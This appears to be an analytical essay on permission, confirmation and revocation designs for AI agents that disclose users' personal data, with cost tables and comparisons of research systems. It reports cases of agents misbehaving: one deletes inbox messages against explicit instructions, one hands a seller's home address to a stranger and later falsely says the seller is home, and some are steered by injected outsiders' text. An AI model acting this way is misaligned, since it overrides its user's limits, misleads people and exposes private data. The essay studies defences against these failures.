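If the agent asks about all 200 disclosures, the user will be tired for most of them. In Anthropic's experiment, professional testers who had seen 50 or more prompts stopped about 5% of dangerous commands. At that rate, if 2 of the 200 disclosures are wrong, the user will stop an average of 0.1 of them (2 × 0.05).

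Suppose a filter flags 80% of wrong disclosures and 5% of harmless actions, and the agent asks only about those. It then asks about 1.6 wrong disclosures and 9.9 harmless actions, or 11.5 actions in total. With so few questions, the user may be as alert as Anthropic's testers were early in a session, when they stopped about 17%. If so, she would stop 1.6 × 0.17 = 0.27 wrong disclosures. That is nearly three times as many as before, with about a seventeenth of the questions, but most of the wrong disclosures still go out.

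If the software blocks everything the filter flags, it stops all 1.6 wrong disclosures and also holds up the 9.9 harmless actions.

The catch rates of 5% and 17% were measured with dangerous commands on a test machine. People may do better when they see their own address or when the question is better. In the study by Hossain and colleagues, people who saw their original instruction, the earlier steps and the consequence refused 76% of unsafe requests, but also 14% of legitimate ones.

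| Policy | Questions | Wrong disclosures stopped | Harmless actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about all 200, 5% catch rate | 200 | 0.1 | Unknown |
| Ask about flagged actions, 17% catch rate | 11.5 | 0.27 | Unknown |
| Ask about flagged actions, 76% catch rate | 11.5 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Block flagged actions | 0 | 1.6 | 9.9 |

Blocking stops the most wrong disclosures in every row, but a better question weakens the case for it. Compared with asking at a 17% catch rate, blocking stops 1.3 more wrong disclosures and holds up as many as 9.9 more harmless actions, so it is the better policy if one wrong disclosure does more harm than about seven and a half held-up actions. Compared with asking at a 76% catch rate, blocking stops only 0.4 more wrong disclosures and holds up 8.5 more harmless actions, so a wrong disclosure would have to do about 22 times as much harm as a held-up action.

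The rate would probably be lower than 76% in daily use, because half the requests in that experiment were unsafe. In the example, about one in seven flagged actions (14%) is wrong, which is still far better than the one in a hundred the user would see if the agent asked about everything. The better question also takes longer. At 33 seconds each, 200 questions would take nearly two hours, and 11.5 would take a little over six minutes.

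Asking about every action would catch more wrong disclosures than asking only about flagged actions if the user's catch rate over 200 questions were more than 80% of her catch rate over 11.5. That is unlikely, given how attention declines. However, the filter's rates are invented, and a filter that missed half of the wrong disclosures would lower the maximum that any policy relying on it could catch.

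### Never, ask, allow with notice, or allow

The same reasoning can be applied to a single disclosure. Let *q* be the probability that the user would object to it. Count the harm of wrongly withholding data as 1, the harm of a wrong disclosure as *k*, and the cost of asking as *c*. Let *f* be the catch rate, the share of wrong disclosures that the user stops when asked. If she approves everything she wants sent, the expected costs are:

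- allow: *qk*
- never: 1 − *q*
- ask: *c* + *q*(1 − *f*)*k*

Asking does the least harm only when *q* is in a middle range. If *q* is very low, asking does more harm than it prevents. If *q* is high, a tired user will approve too many disclosures that the software could have blocked.

Suppose a wrong disclosure is 20 times as harmful as a wrong refusal, and a question is a twentieth as harmful as a wrong refusal. With a catch rate of 17%, the agent should ask when the chance of an objection is between about 1.5% and 5%. With a catch rate of 76%, the range is about 0.3% to 16%. In the example, 14% of the flagged actions are wrong, so the agent should block them if the question is poor (a 17% catch rate) and ask the user if it is good (76%).

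Sensitivity moves the band by changing *k*. If wrongly disclosing a password does 1,000 times the harm of wrongly withholding it, even the better question is worth asking only when the chance of an objection is below about 0.4%. Above that, the software should refuse. For a restaurant preference, where both mistakes do about equal harm, the software should allow any disclosure with less than about a 7% chance of an objection.

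Notifying the user after a disclosure takes less of their attention than asking first, but it suits only small, repeated disclosures, as it did with phone apps. For reversible actions, Yan suggests giving the user a short countdown to cancel or a way to undo the action afterwards. Only the countdown would help with a disclosure, because a disclosure can't be undone.

The table states this as a rule. The user's request and the recipient's role in the task affect *q*. So does any text from outsiders that the agent has read, because that text may be steering the agent.

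| Disclosure | No outsiders' text read | Outsiders' text read |
|---|---|---|
| The user named both the data and the recipient | Allow | Allow if both match her request exactly, otherwise ask |
| A minor detail to someone the task involves, such as free times to a colleague | Allow | Allow with notice |
| A sensitive detail to someone the task involves, such as a home address to a buyer | Ask | Ask, and show whose message prompted it |
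| A sensitive detail to someone with no part in the task | Ask | Never |
| A password, to anyone but the service it belongs to | Never | Never |

"Never" binds the agent and leaves the user free to send the data herself.

The first row needs software that can compare a call with the request. *PAuth*, a proposed authorisation system, makes this comparison. Today's permissions typically let an agent make transfers in general, whereas under PAuth a request to send $100 to Bob would authorise only that transfer. Each value also carries a record of its origin, which a service can check. This matters when a user writes "send my CV to Ben" and the agent finds Ben's address in a stranger's email, because the user did not supply that address.

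The table fits other people's details less well, because a patient or relative might object even if the user says yes. One cautious option is to treat these details one step more strictly than the user's own.

Nobody has tested this rule as a whole. A good test should penalise excessive caution as well as leaks. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) pairs every trap with a control that differs in one detail and where the agent should act, so an agent that always holds back fails the controls. In a test of a seller's agent, the buyer could ask for the address before the seller accepts an offer in the trap, and afterwards in the control.

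### What the question should show

When an agent asks, the user needs enough information to answer. In Matt Robb's case, a useful question would have shown his full street address, named Usman as the recipient, and added that Usman had first written that day and that Robb had not yet accepted an offer.

The table lists recommendations for the question and for the permission that an answer creates. Those marked "Inferred" follow from other evidence and still need a direct test.

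| Recommendation | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Show the user's instruction, the earlier steps and the consequence | Tested; Hossain and colleagues' participants approved fewer unsafe requests |
| Name the exact data and the recipient | Partly tested; Yan's prompts did this, but no group saw vaguer wording |
| Let trusted software write the question | Inferred from attacks on agents |
| Offer a version that reveals less | Inferred from tests in which software made messages vaguer |
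| Include disclosures in a plan the user approves | Inferred from how often users reject plans |
| Remember an answer only for the same item and recipient | Tested for the number of questions, but not for whether people still agree with their first answer |
| End a permission when its task ends | Inferred from phone studies and Robb's sale |

The agent should not write the question, and Sentinel's prompts in Muse already bypass the agent. The agent also should not decide whether to ask. Yan recalls a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her inbox anyway and did not stop when she told it to.

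In PRUDENTIA, ordinary software checks labels to decide when to ask the user, so an attacker cannot persuade the agent to skip a question. Kolluri and colleagues warn that an attacker might still influence what the question displays, and they leave designing a safe display to later work. For instance, a buyer could choose a display name that reads like a message from the marketplace. The software should visibly separate outsiders' text from its own and show an identifier that the recipient cannot choose freely.

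Tracking data also helps an agent word its question accurately. In the attack that put a social security number in place of a phone number, the outgoing email looked harmless to a reviewing model. GAAP traces the number back to its entry in the private store, so it can label it as a social security number in the question, however the number is described in the email.

Naming the source is not always enough, because a user asked about "the contents of file2.txt" may not remember what the file contains. If the agent has summarised the file, she also needs to see the text it will send, because the summary may leave out everything she would have objected to.

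A yes-or-no question also forces the woman with the oncology appointment to accept or reject the whole message. She would probably prefer a third option, telling her colleague that she is busy on Thursday without saying why. The software could offer that version beside the original, but a model would have to write it and could get it wrong.

### Approving disclosures as part of a plan

Users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its individual prompts, so a plan could be a good place to list what the agent expects to disclose. A seller would see a line saying the agent will give the buyer her home address after she accepts an offer, and she could change it before any buyer has written.

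A plan can also combine several decisions. If a trip requires the agent to give a passport number to an airline and an arrival time to a hotel, the user can consider both at once. The plan also shows her what the disclosures are for, which a prompt in the middle of the task might leave out.

Users often approve a plan before they know who will receive their data. A seller may not have a buyer yet, and a traveler may not know which hotel the agent will pick. Approval of a plan should therefore cover only recipients who are named or who meet a condition that software can check, such as being the buyer whose offer the seller accepted. The agent must ask before it discloses data to anyone else.

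*Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that limits stay in place when an agent changes its plan, and that permission systems separate what an agent may do from what the user asked for. If the first hotel is full and the agent turns to a booking site, the user's approval to share data with the hotel should not carry over to the site.

A broad approval can stop an agent from asking a question the user would have wanted. PRUDENTIA lets an agent send a message if every recipient may read the data, or if no untrusted text has influenced the decision to send. Once the user endorses a stranger's email, PRUDENTIA treats its text as trusted. If the email asks for her address, the agent could then disclose it without asking her again, even though she may have meant only that the email was genuine.

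### How far should "always" reach?

*Janus* (Brigham, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) presents software for comparing ways of involving users in an agent's permissions. It tests six permission assistants in three scenarios, with three kinds of simulated user. One assistant turned a single decision into a broader rule. According to Yan's summary, a rule that suited the first case might not fit a later one.

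Their example of an ambiguous request shows why. Someone emails to ask for the details of a family reunion, and only the user can tell whether the sender is a relative. If she says yes to a cousin, the software could record a permission for that cousin, for people who say they are relatives, or for anyone who asks about the reunion. All three rules fit her answer, but the last two would let a stranger get the details.

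Brigham and colleagues found that user input could greatly improve privacy and security, that help from a model could reduce the work this required of users, and that no design was best in every setting. Because the users were simulated, the results are better evidence of how rules work once they are set than of which rules real people would choose.

The safest reading of "always" is therefore the narrowest one that still saves a question: the same item going to the same recipient for the same task. Software that proposes a wider rule should show examples of what the rule would allow and let the user decline. Yan similarly suggests showing people the kinds of action that an "ask" rule would prompt them about. How people feel about the controls is a poor guide to whether such a design works, because Yan's participants reported a similar sense of control under all three designs, including the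 one that let the most overreach through.

A permission granted as "always" also needs to expire at some point. Permission to give a buyer an address has no purpose after the sale, so it could lapse when the seller marks the item as sold. For tasks with no clear end, such as answering a colleague's scheduling requests, the permission could expire if the agent has not used it for some months, just as Android resets permissions for unused apps.

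Users cannot always withdraw a permission early. Only six of the 21 research systems that Michael and Roesner surveyed clearly let users change or revoke a permission, and two of those six allow this only between sessions. Michael and Roesner also tested Claude Cowork in late May and early June 2026. Once a session had access to a folder, it kept that access, even when the user reopened the session later. New sessions started without access. The only ways they found to remove the access permanently were to use the operating system's controls or uninstall the app.

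A list of permissions with a "remove" button would help, but it can mislead users about what an agent can still access. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes a system in which each permission joins an action to a resource, such as reading one day's calendar events, and users can view and remove permissions on a dashboard. The software allows any call that the remaining permissions together cover. Suppose a user lets an agent read her January card transactions and also her five most recent ones. If she removes the January permission, the agent can still read any January transactions among the latest five. After each removal, the dashboard should show what the agent can still access.

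Withdrawal stops only future transfers. GAAP's disclosure log could show which recipients already have the data, so that the user can ask them to delete it.

### The address sale under each design

The table replays the moment when Usman asked where to come. Every row except the first is inferred from how the design works.

| Design | What happens when Usman asks for the address |
|---|---|
| Muse as Robb set it up | Muse sends the address without a question |
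| GAAP | Robb gets a question about his address and Usman, and his answer covers Usman from then on |
| PRUDENTIA | Robb has to approve the message, unless he has endorsed Usman's messages |
| A design that widens single decisions | Robb gets a question about Usman, but a "yes" may cover every later buyer |
| The tiered rule, with the sale approved as a plan | The agent withholds the address until Robb accepts an offer, then sends it to that buyer |

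GAAP would also have asked about each of the five friends who later tested Muse. Its question would have been clearest if Robb had stored his address as a named item. If the agent had found the address in the Marketplace listing, GAAP might have asked only whether to share the listing's contents with Usman, and Robb could easily have approved that without thinking of his address.

Timing is harder for GAAP. If Robb had agreed to share the address when Usman first wrote, the permission would have remained even if they then failed to agree on a price or moved the visit to another day. PRUDENTIA would have asked again for the next message that contained the address, but only the plan makes sharing it conditional on an accepted offer.

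All the designs that ask can delay a sale. Robb was out that evening, so a question might have sat on his phone for hours. Usman would have had to wait too, and might have bought another keyboard. For most sellers, losing a sale is less serious than having a stranger show up at their door.

None of these checks on the address would have caught Muse's later message, "Yep I'm here!" The message was false and contained no stored item for GAAP to trace. If it had been true, a stranger would have learned from it that Robb was at home. To catch such a message, the agent would need a rule against saying where the user is without asking, and software would have to recognise such a statement in ordinary conversation.
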